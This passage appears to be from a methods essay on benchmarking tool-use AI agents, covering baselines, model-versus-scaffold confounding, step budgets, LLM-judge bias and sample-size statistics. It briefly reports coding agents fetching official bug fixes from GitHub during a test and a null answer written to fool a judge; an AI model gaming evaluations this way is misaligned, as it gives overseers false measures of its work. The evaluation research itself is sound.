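A reference that was mid-strength in 2023 will not stay so as agents improve. Don-Yehiya and colleagues stress that whether a model is "mediocre" depends on which models are being compared. Their experiment with 11 older models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also much weaker models such as Falcon 40B. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the third-best reference in that experiment, and using it put only 2 of 55 model pairs in the wrong order.

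GPT-3.5 with ReAct can still play this role for small models like those that Zhe and colleagues tested. Among agents built on the strongest current models, it would almost certainly rank last. Transitivity would then not determine the order of any two candidates, and few comparisons with it would be informative.

Suppose two such agents each win 95% of their comparisons with GPT-3.5 using ReAct, with no ties. Their verdicts can differ only on tasks that exactly one of them loses, which make up at most 10% of the total, or 76 of StableToolBench's 765 tasks. If they lose on the same tasks, their verdicts are identical on every task. Both agents win on at least 689 tasks, even if one consistently finds better answers than the other.

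## Does a gain over GPT-3.5 ReAct show that the new method caused it?

A win over GPT-3.5 with ReAct shows that the whole agent did better than the reference system, but rarely why. A typical recent candidate has a newer model, a new scaffold, extra training, a better way of finding the right APIs and a higher limit on calls. If all five differ, a single win rate can't show how much each contributed, a problem statisticians call confounding.

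Confounding matters a great deal to a developer who wants to reuse the scaffold with another model, but little to a customer choosing between finished agents, who will get the model and the scaffold together. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* estimated the reliability of agent benchmark rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of complete agents scored between 0.94 and 0.99, and rankings of the underlying models between 0.15 and 0.84. More tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.10, because much of the uncertainty comes from having tried so few scaffolds.

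### A new planner and a newer model

In *Beyond ReAct*, Wei, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen3 models to plan all the tool calls in advance, including which can run in parallel. GPT-4o then carries out the plan. On StableToolBench, the system with the largest planner had a solvable pass rate of 59.8% and a win rate of 55.0% against GPT-3.5 with ReAct. Wei and colleagues compare the 59.8% pass rate with 48.2% for GPT-4 with ReAct and conclude that good planning can matter more than "raw model capability".

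GPT-4 is an older model than GPT-4o, and the table has no row for GPT-4o with ReAct. The planner added nothing if that agent would have passed 60% of the tasks, and 15 points if it would have passed 45%. The table also lists GPT-3.5 with DFSDT at 66.7% and 65.5%, so an older model with an older scaffold did better on both scores.

The results do support the narrower claim that a better planner helps this system. With GPT-4o carrying out the plans each time, enlarging the planner from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters raised the pass rate from 51.9% to 59.8% and the win rate from 46.4% to 55.0%. We don't know how the system compares with GPT-4o working alone. Extra attempts probably don't explain the gain over GPT-3.5 ReAct, since the agent averaged 2.3 steps per task and GPT-3.5 ReAct took between 4.3 and 5.3, depending on the task group.

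### Dividing the credit in ToolLLM

The original ToolBench results allow a better analysis, because Qin and colleagues tested two models with each of two scaffolds. These are the win rates over GPT-3.5 with ReAct, in percent, with the gains in points:

| Model | ReAct | DFSDT | Gain from DFSDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 50 by definition | 64.3 | 14.3 |
| GPT-4 | 64.4 | 70.4 | 6.0 |
| Gain from GPT-4 | 14.4 | 6.1 | 20.4 for both changes |

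DFSDT adds 14.3 points to the win rate of an agent that uses GPT-3.5 and 6.0 points to that of one that uses GPT-4. A paper that reported only the 70.4% could attribute anywhere from 6.0 to 14.3 points to DFSDT. Averaging the two figures attributes about 10 points to DFSDT and leaves about 10 for the model, but this is a convention for dividing the gain and doesn't predict what DFSDT would add to a third model.

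If the two gains added up, GPT-4 with DFSDT would score 78.7%. The actual score is lower, partly because scores are compressed far from 50%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, which accounts for this compression, two independent improvements of this size would give 76.5%, still 6 points above the actual score. The rest of the gap is probably because GPT-4 and DFSDT partly fix the same failures. For example, when GPT-3.5 sends a bad request to the shopping API while looking for a birthday gift, DFSDT can abandon that path and try another, but GPT-4 may never send the bad request in the first place.

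The overlap is even larger in the StableToolBench scores that Wei and colleagues list. GPT-4 with ReAct has a win rate of 58.7%, GPT-3.5 with DFSDT 65.5%, and GPT-4 with DFSDT 64.2%. Changing only the method to DFSDT put the win rate 15.5 points above 50%, while changing both the method and the model put it 14.2 points above. A reader who saw only the last figure might credit GPT-4 with much of a gain that DFSDT achieved without it.

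Qin and colleagues also isolated the effect of tool retrieval. ToolLLaMA with DFSDT gained 3.1 points when a search model picked its APIs, which they attribute to the search model sometimes finding a better API than the one used to write the request. The effect of training is harder to determine because their main results don't include LLaMA-2 7B before its training on ToolBench. The training probably mattered a lot, since two related chat-trained models, Vicuna and Alpaca, passed no tasks.

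### How much comes from extra attempts?

The preliminary test by Qin and colleagues controlled for DFSDT's larger budget by restarting ReAct, a baseline they call ReACT@N. A task counted as passed if any of the runs succeeded. The results vary by task type:

| Tasks | ReAct pass rate (%) | ReACT@N pass rate (%) | DFSDT pass rate (%) | Share of DFSDT's gain that ReACT@N matched (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
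| I1 | 37.8 | 49.4 | 58.0 | 57 |
| I2 | 40.6 | 49.4 | 70.6 | 29 |
| I3 | 27.6 | 34.6 | 62.8 | 20 |
| Average | 35.3 | 44.5 | 63.8 | 32 |

Restarting ReAct achieved more than half of DFSDT's gain on the single-tool tasks. It helped much less on the multi-tool tasks, perhaps because each restart discards the earlier steps, while DFSDT keeps the useful part of a path and shows the model what it has already tried.

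The remaining 19 points are good evidence for the search method, although some of them may come from the scoring quirks that widened DFSDT's lead in Guo and colleagues' reruns. ReACT@N appears only in this preliminary test of pass rates, so the 64.3% win rate has no control for budget.

Huang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *What Affects the Stability of Tool Learning?*, measured how many more tokens (pieces of text) DFSDT uses than ReAct on 200 single-tool tasks from ToolBench. GPT-3.5 succeeded on 54.0% of the tasks with ReAct, using about 15,000 tokens per task, and on 69.5% with DFSDT, using about 37,000. They counted a task as a success if the agent used all the tools that human experts considered necessary, which also favors agents that try more tools.

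The same study changed only ReAct's step limit. Raising it from 6 to 12 increased GPT-3.5's success rate from 32.5% to 54.0%, a larger gain than DFSDT produced. At 14 steps the rate was 51.5%, so the extra two steps didn't help. For DeepSeek's chat model, the success rate rose from 5.5% at 6 steps to 43.5% at 14. A researcher who gives a new scaffold 12 steps and the baseline 6 could therefore report a gain of about 20 points even if the scaffold itself had no effect.

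### ReAct as a proper control

ReAct is still a reasonable baseline because it is simple, works with any model that can call tools, and shows what a model can do without an elaborate scaffold. If it runs with the same model, tools and budget as the candidate, any consistent difference must come from the scaffold. In 2023, GPT-3.5 with ReAct was nearly such a control for GPT-3.5 with DFSDT, since only the budget differed. It was no longer a control in later papers that kept GPT-3.5 in the baseline but used newer models in their own agents.

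The right control depends on which part of the agent the researchers want to credit:

- For a new scaffold, the control is ReAct with the candidate's own model.
- For a training method, it is the same model before that training, in the same scaffold.
- For a retrieval method, it is the same agent with the old retriever.

Everything else should stay the same, including the tasks, the API responses and the total cost. Differences in access can matter more than the method. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested coding agents on known software bugs and initially let them use the web. In 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent fetched the official fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off web access for every agent. If only one scaffold had been able to reach GitHub, it would have looked far better than the others.

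Testing every combination of five changes, each either present or absent, takes 32 agents, or 24,480 attempts on StableToolBench's 765 tasks. Removing one change at a time from the finished agent takes six agents and 4,590 attempts, but it can miss gains that either of two changes would produce without the other. In the ToolLLM results, replacing DFSDT with ReAct in the best agent lowers the win rate by 6.0 points, and replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 lowers it by 6.1. That leaves 8.3 points of the 20.4-point gain over GPT-3.5 ReAct not attributed to either change.

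### Which recent papers isolate the method?

Dang, Dao and Jiang (2026), in *Open, Reliable, and Collective*, come close to the full design. They built a collection of 42 tools and compared it with an existing set of 13, using several scaffolds and two models on 15 benchmarks. OctoTools is a scaffold that separates planning from execution, and MultiAgent splits a request among specialized agents. These are the average accuracies:

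| Model | Scaffold | 13 tools (%) | 42 tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | ReAct | 49.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | OctoTools | 45.8 | 56.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | ReAct | 74.2 | 78.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | OctoTools | 71.1 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | MultiAgent | 71.7 | 75.2 |

Suppose a paper had proposed OctoTools with GPT-5 mini and the new tools, and compared it only with GPT-4o mini using ReAct and the old tools. It would have reported a gain of almost 27 points. But ReAct with the same new model and tools scores 78.1%, so the OctoTools scaffold lowered the score by about 2 points. Most of the gain came from the model, and the rest came from the tools.

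MultiAgent helped on the hardest group of tasks, text questions from the general-assistant benchmark GAIA. With GPT-5 mini and the new tools, it scored 66.1% and ReAct scored 55.9%. This advantage is not visible in the average over all 15 benchmarks.

Several other papers keep the model fixed. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) ran seven single-agent and multi-agent workflows on GPT-4.1 and found that extra agents helped on some benchmarks and hurt on others. The workflows shared step limits but made different numbers of calls. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) found that one agent could match workflows made of several copies of the same model, at a lower cost. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) tests how well agents organize scattered records. It pairs each of nine models with each of five scaffolds, including a plain ReAct loop.

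Papers that use ToolBench tasks are less consistent. *ToolGate* compares scaffolds fairly within each of four models, but its win rates for GPT-5.2 agents still use Qwen3-235B with ReAct as the reference. In Zhe and colleagues' results, the two leading agents differ in both model and scaffold, so their order doesn't show which scaffold is better. In the older *SwissNYF* paper, TOPGUN with GPT-4 beat GPT-4 with ReAct in 81.1% of comparisons. Because both agents used the same model, this is better evidence for the scaffold than TOPGUN's 86.5% win rate against GPT-3.5.

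### An old problem in search research

Search engine researchers met the same problem much earlier. *Improvements that don't add up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) examined a decade of papers on ad hoc retrieval, the task of finding relevant documents for a new query in a fixed collection. Dozens of experiments reported improvements, often statistically significant, but the paper found little evidence that the technology had improved over the decade. The baselines were often worse than the median system from the original TREC competitions, which had supplied the test collections, and only a handful of new results beat the best original system.

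In *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, a workshop paper from the same year, Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues tabulated 108 papers, which used 83 different test collections between them. On one popular collection, the freely available search system Terrier beat all but four of the results published since its release in 2005. Results did improve steadily on another task, finding the key pages on a topic. They argue that even a significant gain over a poor baseline shouldn't merit publication by itself, because the method may not help a stronger system. DFSDT is a mild case of this, since it added less than half as many points to GPT-4 as to GPT-3.5.

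Lin (2018) complained nine years later that researchers in the field still compared their results with "cherry-picked" alternatives. A shared baseline like GPT-3.5 with ReAct prevents that, because authors can't choose an especially weak baseline for their own paper. But if nobody replaces the shared baseline as newer systems improve, it becomes too weak for every paper that uses it.

Similar problems appeared in research on agents. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, reran three well-known coding agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. They added three simple baselines that the agents' own papers had not tried:

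- Retry calls the model up to five times, until its code passes the example tests.
- Warming does the same but makes the output more random with each attempt.
- Escalation starts with a cheap model and moves to more expensive ones after each failure.

Warming was about as accurate as the best agent. The agents Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming. LATS, which explores alternative paths much as DFSDT does, cost over 50 times as much as warming. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet shown that planning, reflection or debugging caused the gains.

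This result may not carry over to ToolBench. On HumanEval, the program can use the example tests to decide when to stop retrying, but no automatic test can check a ToolBench answer such as a Spider-Woman mask for a birthday surprise. ReACT@N avoided this problem by having the evaluator decide whether any attempt had succeeded, but an agent in real use couldn't rely on the evaluator. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that the more complex methods might help on harder programming tasks.

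### Do elaborate scaffolds still beat a plain loop?

With current models, elaborate scaffolds often have no advantage over simple ones on coding tasks. Liu and Han ran seven models with Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal loop that gives the model only a command line. On 445 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Claude Code's average lead over the minimal loop was 0.2 points across the four models tested, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. On the hardest tasks, switching scaffolds typically changed 13% of the outcomes, the same share as rerunning an agent without changing anything.

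Minimal agents also scored higher than more elaborate ones in other studies. In *SWE-Serve* (2026), mini-SWE-agent scored 75.5% with both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, while the model developers' own scaffolds scored 73.6% (Codex) and 69.8% (Claude Code). *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 on research tasks and found that a minimal agent did better than Hermes Agent (64.6%) and Claude Code (62.2%).

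METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) measured the longest tasks, by human working time, that an agent can usually complete. Claude Opus 4.5 did no better with Claude Code than with ReAct on the same token budget, and giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed the result.

Scaffolds seem to matter more for weaker models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected published results on software tasks. GPT-4o scored between 23.2% and 38.8% depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites a comparison of small coding models in which the scaffold changed one model's score by up to 44 points. Some large gaps may reflect how well researchers connected a scaffold to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a scaffold that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection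 and 73.4% with a complete one.

There are exceptions among newer models too. Liu and Han found that OpenCode beat the minimal loop by 14 points on the hardest tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but trailed it by about 9 points on the larger set with Qwen3.8-27B. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) compared seven scaffolds on three models and found substantial differences. Hermes Agent, which lost to a minimal agent on research tasks, came first on all three models.

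The type of task may explain some of these differences. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared mini-SWE-agent with OpenCode on ten models. OpenCode, the more complex scaffold, helped stronger models less than weaker ones at fixing bugs, but more at open-ended work such as writing a whole program. The paper then added components to the minimal loop one at a time. Better file tools and specialized helper agents gave the most reliable gains, while compressing the agent's history and adding general-purpose helpers could lower the score. The combined additions raised the scores of two strong models by 7.4 and 6.2 points.

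*Life After Benchmark Saturation* gives a different reason to keep several scaffolds. This 2026 study used CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. For each task, at least one scaffold succeeded with Claude Opus 4.5, and the same was true of GPT-5.4. The study concludes that scaffolds change which tasks a model can solve. Luck could explain part of this result, though, because taking the best result for each task from several reruns of one scaffold would also raise the score.

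The largest advantage for elaborate scaffolds was on GAIA, whose tasks involve searching the web and reading files and are closer to ToolBench's than bug fixing is. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared ReAct with two scaffolds that plan before acting. On the harder questions, excluding runs affected by a software fault, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with a team of planner, actor and rater. Counting those runs as failures reduced the gap to 14 points. The team had no clear advantage over ReAct for GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

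Extra attempts can't easily explain the gain for Opus, since ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per harder question across the five models, while the team averaged only 9. But ReAct had a web browser instead of the search tool the other scaffolds had, and it lacked their text editor. Starace acknowledges that the comparison with ReAct therefore measures the scaffold and the tools together.

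## How much of a measured difference is judge error or chance?

Rerunning the reference system and comparing it with its own first run shows how noisy a win rate is, because the score should be 50%. When Guo and colleagues did this on 200 single-tool tasks, two reruns of GPT-3.5 with ReAct scored 46.5% and 53.0%. The difference could only have come from variation in the agent's runs, the live APIs or the judge's verdicts.

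The reruns' win rates differed from 50% by 3.5 and 3.0 points, about as much as one should expect from chance. When an agent is compared with itself, either run is equally likely to win each task, and the share of heads in 200 tosses of a fair coin typically differs from 50% by about 3.5 points.

GPT-3.5 with DFSDT averaged a 52.7% win rate over three runs, but someone who ran it only once could have reported a gain of 6 points or a loss of 2. Qin and colleagues had reported 60.5% for the same pair of agents on the same 200 tasks.

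### How often is the judge right?

Qin and colleagues found that their GPT-3.5 judge agreed with human annotators on 80.3% of win-rate comparisons. Guo and colleagues later had three annotators label 50 comparisons. GPT-3.5 was right on 56% of them and GPT-4 Turbo on 78%. Random guessing would be right on 50% if the only possible verdicts were win and lose.

These figures are rough because they come from only 50 comparisons. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 42% to 69% for GPT-3.5 and from 65% to 87% for GPT-4 Turbo. But 80.3% is well outside the GPT-3.5 range, probably because the 50 comparisons were harder on average. Qin and colleagues used 300 tasks and two agents, GPT-3.5 with ReAct and GPT-3.5 with DFSDT. On many of those tasks one agent passed and the other failed, which makes the better solution easy to pick. The 50 comparisons came from the later experiments, in which the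 judge compared only pairs that the pass results had not settled.

A rough calculation suggests that this could explain most of the gap. Suppose the judge was right on 56% of the pairs in which both agents passed or both failed, and on all the other pairs. Its overall accuracy would be 80.3% if both agents passed or both failed in 45% of pairs. The published pass rates imply a share of 47% if the two agents' successes were independent. But two agents that use the same model probably succeed on many of the same tasks, so the real share was likely higher.

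### Random errors and steady preferences

Random errors pull a win rate towards 50%. If the candidate truly deserves to win a share W of the comparisons, and the judge is right with probability a whichever side is better, the measured share is

1/2 + (2a − 1)(W − 1/2).

A candidate that deserves a 70% win rate would score 61.2% with a judge that is right 78% of the time, and 52.4% with one that is right 56% of the time. The less accurate judge would split the pairs in which both agents passed or both failed almost evenly, regardless of the solutions' quality. This may partly explain why pass rates alone predict the original ToolBench win rates better than they predict win rates judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

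Errors of this kind shrink the gaps between candidates but keep their order. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general version of this result for judges that score single answers. With two possible scores, any judge that does better than chance and has the same error rates for every candidate will rank the candidates correctly, given enough data. With three or more scores, the true ranking may be impossible to recover even from unlimited data.

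Misjudged ties can reverse the ranking of two candidates. Suppose that, in 100 comparisons with the baseline, correct judging would give candidate A 50 wins and 50 losses, and candidate B 30 wins, 50 ties and 20 losses. If a tie counts as half a win, B should lead by 55% to 50%. If the judge records every tie as a loss, A leads by 50% to 30%, even though the judge applied the same rule to both candidates.

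Steady preferences do more damage, because they push the score in one direction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge by two numbers: its sensitivity q₁, which here is the share of true wins that it records as wins, and its specificity q₀, the share of true losses that it records as losses. The measured win rate is then

q₁W + (1 − q₀)(1 − W).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) used human labels to estimate that GPT-4o mini had a sensitivity of 0.81 and a specificity of 0.50 when judging Claude 4 Opus against Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the formula, a candidate with a true win rate of 50% would score 65.5% with this judge.

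If researchers know q₁ and q₀, they can solve the formula for W, which involves dividing by q₁ + q₀ − 1. That divisor is 0.31 in this example, so the correction also makes the sampling error about three times as large. In the same paper, this standard correction produced intervals too wide to be useful, while newer methods that combine the judge's verdicts with a sample of human labels gave narrower ones.

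### Longer answers, more calls and familiar models

In chat evaluation, judges' best-known consistent preference is for longer answers. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, added in 2024, uses a regression to estimate how much the difference in length affects the verdicts, then predicts the win rate for answers of equal length. It corrects only for length, and later that year Zheng, Pang and colleagues got a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% from a "null model" that gave every prompt the same irrelevant text, written to mislead the judge.

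Answer length can still change which model ranks higher. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had three judges compare chat models' answers with AlpacaEval's reference answers. All three ranked Qwen3-235B above Claude Opus 4.5, whose answers were about 43% shorter. On the prompts where each model's answer was close in length to the reference answer, two of the three judges ranked Opus higher.

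Stronger judges seem to be less easily swayed by length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested fifteen judges and found a strong preference for length in cheap ones and none in frontier ones. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on the chat benchmark MT-Bench, and all of them scored below 0.011 on its measure of length bias. However, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) used deliberately tricky pairs and added harmless padding to answers. On its measure, the smallest Qwen3 judge scored 0.547 and MiniMax's models still scored about 0.13. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that length bias differs between model families and that formatting can have a large effect of its own.

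None of these studies judged ToolBench solutions, where the judge is instructed to favor thoroughness. For example, when a user wants a birthday surprise for a fan of Hailee Steinfeld, an agent that checks three shops can beat one that finds a good mask in the first shop. This verdict is correct under ToolEval's rules, but a user in a hurry might disagree. A length correction would not remove this preference, because the extra calls don't necessarily make the final answer longer.

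Judges may also favor models related to themselves. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found this tendency among judges that assess images as well as text. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, Ayyagari's Gemini 2.5 Pro judge ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B, while the three Claude judges ranked Qwen3-235B higher. However, a length limit had cut off some answers, and the judges may have penalized this differently. In the original ToolBench test, GPT-3.5 was both the judge and the reference system's model. Any preference for its own style would have lowered the scores of Claude-2 and GPT-4, but not necessarily those of GPT-3.5 with DFSDT.

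### What repeated verdicts can fix

Taking the most frequent of several verdicts, as ToolEval and StableToolBench do, removes some random variation but can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. Yang and colleagues measured the correlation between a judge's errors across repeated verdicts and found values between 0.944 and 0.972 for Qwen3 judges, where 1 would mean that the judge always repeats its errors. The smallest judge was right on 46.3% of pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

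A judge isn't fully repeatable even when its version is fixed and its randomness is set to zero. Ayyagari ran each judge ten times on identical inputs. Two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro differed on about 5% of verdicts. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13% of its verdicts on Arena-Hard, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed nearly 10% on AlpacaEval. These changes mostly averaged out over hundreds of prompts. No candidate switched between beating the reference and losing to it, though some candidates next to each other in the ranking swapped places.

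The small error ranges in StableToolBench's table of pass rates reflect only variation in the judge's evaluations, because Guo and colleagues ran each agent once and had the judge evaluate that run three times. On the 61 I3 tasks, the 1106 snapshot of GPT-3.5 with ReAct scored 55.7 ± 0.0, meaning that all three evaluations gave the same total. The agent's score could still differ on a second run or on 61 other tasks.

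### Replacing the judge

Researchers eventually have to replace judge models that are retired, and many expect newer judges to be stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026) tested this in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* by having three pairs of open models score the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on a specially built test set, but not clearly stricter on a larger pool.

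Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the larger pool the same score. It wrote specific comments on each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, it could tell good proposals from flawed ones. Its scores did not reflect this difference. A program that used it to select the top 30% would have changed 59% of its selection. The same model scored code reviews without this problem.

Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each kind of change. If every score shifts by the same amount, researchers can recalibrate the old ones. If the order of the scores changes, they have to rescore everything with the new judge. If the new judge no longer separates good work from bad, they shouldn't use it for that task. Zhang and Yang suggest about 200 judge calls on examples of known quality to find out which case applies.

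StableToolBench's change of judge in May 2024 may have affected some systems' pass rates more than others', since the pass rate of GPT-4 Turbo with DFSDT fell much further than the reference system's.

Changing the judge can change how models rank even when they are all compared with the same opponent. Ayyagari found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its successor, Sonnet 4.6, ordered about 5 of 45 pairs of chat models differently on Arena-Hard. Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed on about 13. A newer release of a judge is not necessarily more accurate. In Yang and colleagues' tests, moving from one MiniMax release to the next did not reliably improve accuracy on any of three sets of comparisons.

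For tool-use agents, *ToolOmni* provides a useful check, because it reports average solvable pass rates from three judges:

| Agent | GPT-5 (%) | Gemini 3 (%) | Qwen2.5-32B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolOmni | 54.1 | 32.0 | 79.2 |
| ChatGPT | 41.7 | 32.2 | 54.6 |
| ToolLLaMA v2 | 42.2 | 30.3 | 53.0 |

Under Gemini 3, ToolOmni is level with ChatGPT, or 0.2 points behind, although the paper concludes that ToolOmni leads under every judge. Its lead over ChatGPT is 12 points under GPT-5 and 25 under Qwen2.5-32B. The researchers had used Qwen2.5-32B to check the solutions that ToolOmni learned from, and ToolOmni is a Qwen model. Either fact could have raised its score with that judge.

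### How far chance can move a score

Even a perfect judge would leave the uncertainty that comes from testing a limited number of tasks. If a candidate wins a share W of n comparisons without ties, the standard error of its win rate is

SE = √(W(1 − W)/n).

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. These are the margins for a score near 50%:

| Number of tasks | Where it occurs | Margin (points) |
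|---|---|---|
| 61 | I3 on StableToolBench | ±12.5 |
| 100 | I3 on the original ToolBench | ±9.8 |
| 200 | Each other group on the original ToolBench | ±6.9 |
| 765 | All of StableToolBench | ±3.5 |
| 1,100 | All of the original ToolBench | ±3.0 |

Counting ties as half a win makes the margins slightly smaller, while averaging the task groups without weights makes them slightly larger, because the small I3 group counts as much as the others. For StableToolBench, the margin for an unweighted average is about 3.8 points. ToolLLaMA's 47.7% is within that margin of 50%, so it is compatible with parity, but its corrected average of 46.1% is just outside. The original 64.3% for GPT-3.5 with DFSDT is far outside, so the choice of tasks is very unlikely to explain that result.

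The simple formula works poorly near 0% and 100%. For an agent that wins 58 of 61 comparisons, the interval extends beyond 100%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 86.5% to 98.3%.

### ToolOmni's 50% and its 10-point lead

Given the right tools, ToolOmni, a 4-billion-parameter agent, had win rates of 52.76% on I1, 56.60% on I2 and 40.98% on I3. These percentages match 86 wins in 163 tasks, 60 in 106 and 25 in 61, and those task counts are the sizes of three of StableToolBench's six groups. The total is 171 wins in 330 tasks, or 51.8%. The standard error is 2.75 points, so the 95% interval runs from 46.4% to 57.2%, and the result cannot be distinguished from an even 50%.

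The paper nevertheless reports a lead of about 10 points on a different test, in which each agent had to find its own tools. ToolOmni averaged 50.16% over the three groups, and GPT-3.5 with a separate search model averaged 39.77%. The paper doesn't name the reference system, but it leaves the win rate of GPT-3.5 with supplied tools blank, which suggests that this agent was the reference.

Both results can be true because the two opponents differed. ToolOmni was about as good as GPT-3.5 when GPT-3.5 was given the right tools, and better when GPT-3.5 had to rely on the search model. Saying only that ToolOmni "beats GPT-3.5 by 10 points" would hide this difference.

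In the search test, ToolOmni won 169 of 330 comparisons with the reference solutions and GPT-3.5 won 138, a lead of 31 tasks or 9.4 points. Treating the two scores as independent gives a 95% interval of about 2 to 17 points for the lead, but they are not independent, because both agents attempted the same tasks and were compared with the same solutions.

### Paired tests

A paired test such as McNemar's uses this overlap. It counts only the tasks on which one agent beat the reference and the other lost to it. If ToolOmni alone wins on b tasks and GPT-3.5 alone wins on c, the test statistic is (b − c)/√(b + c). A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level.

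The published scores fix b − c at 31 but leave b + c open. All of these cases fit them:

| Both beat the reference | Only ToolOmni does | Only GPT-3.5 does | Test result | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 103 | 66 | 35 | 3.08 | 0.002 |
| 71 | 98 | 67 | 2.41 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 166 | 135 | 1.79 | 0.07 |

The middle row is close to what independent scores would give. The last row is unlikely because many of the same tasks are usually easy for both agents, so the lead is probably more than chance. Publishing the verdict on each task would settle the question without another run.

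Making many comparisons also requires a stricter threshold for significance. Even when two agents are equally good, about one test in twenty will appear significant. Yang and colleagues made 18 comparisons between neighboring versions of their judges, and only two remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

### How many tasks would be enough?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated how many informative comparisons, meaning tasks on which two candidates get different verdicts against the reference, a test needs to detect a given advantage. Suppose the better candidate does better on 55% of these tasks and worse on 45%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this with a one-sided test at the 5% level, the number needed is

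n = ((1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05)² ≈ 617.

The 1.645 limits false alarms to 5%, the 0.842 gives the 80% chance of detection, and the 0.05 is the distance between 55% and an even split. Dividing 617 by the share of informative comparisons gives the size of the whole benchmark:

| Split on informative tasks | Informative comparisons needed | Total if 61% are informative | Total if 45% are informative |
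|---|---|---|---|
| 55:45 | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60:40 | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 70:30 | 37 | 61 | 83 |

StableToolBench's 765 tasks are too few to detect the 55:45 split in the first row, and its 61 I3 tasks are enough, at best, to detect a 70:30 split. If half the comparisons are informative and there are no ties, a 55:45 split corresponds to a 5-point gap between the two win rates, which is about the size of many published improvements.

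These numbers apply only if the researchers predicted beforehand which candidate would be better. A two-sided test, which allows for either outcome, needs about 780 informative comparisons instead of 617. A poor choice of reference raises the number of tasks needed much further. If two agents each beat GPT-3.5 with ReAct on 95% of tasks, at most a tenth of the comparisons are informative, and detecting a 55:45 split would take at least 6,170 tasks.

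Verdicts that distinguish narrow wins from clear ones help somewhat, because the Wilcoxon signed-rank test can use that difference. In a simulation by Don-Yehiya and colleagues where 54% of comparisons were informative, the Wilcoxon test needed 930 tasks, compared with 1,143 for the simpler test.

### The bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty by simulation, and it easily handles ties and unweighted averages. For StableToolBench, a program would draw 765 tasks at random from the benchmark's 765, with repeats allowed, so some tasks would appear more than once and others not at all. It would keep both agents' verdicts on each task together, recalculate the two win rates, and repeat the whole process thousands of times. If the leading agent stays ahead in 99% of the samples, its lead is unlikely to depend on which tasks happened to be in the benchmark.

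Ayyagari applied this method to ten chat models, with 20,000 samples for each pair of adjacent models in the ranking. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, 6 of the 9 pairs on Arena-Hard and 4 of the 9 on AlpacaEval kept their order in fewer than 95% of samples. Averaging out the judge's variation between runs did not change these counts. Most of the uncertainty came from the limited number of prompts, so adding prompts would have reduced it more than rerunning the judge.

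A bootstrap cannot detect a judge's steady preference, because every sample contains it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when two systems are nearly tied, even a modest remaining bias can create a false winner. More tasks would make that wrong answer look more certain. The paper recommends stating which sources of randomness an interval covers. For a tool-use agent, these include the choice of tasks, the judge's verdicts and the agent's own runs. Ayyagari's intervals leave out variation between runs, because each chat model answered every prompt only once.

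## How should the reference system be chosen and updated as models improve?

If GPT-3.5 with ReAct remains the reference, an agent's score from 2026 is comparable to one from 2023, provided that the judge, the tasks and the API responses also stay the same. Keeping the same reference is also cheap. But strong agents' scores cluster near 100%. Updating the reference as models improve keeps the best agents distinguishable, but each update starts a new series of scores.

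For StableToolBench, a rough calculation estimates when the old reference stops being useful. Detecting a 60:40 split between two candidates takes about 153 tasks on which they get different verdicts against the reference, a fifth of the 765 tasks. If both candidates win a share W of their comparisons and their losses are independent, their verdicts differ on a share 2W(1 − W) of the tasks, which falls below a fifth once W passes 89%. Real agents often fail the same hard tasks, so the limit probably comes sooner. It seems sensible to start preparing a new reference when the leading agents' win rates reach about 80%.

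### What AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard did

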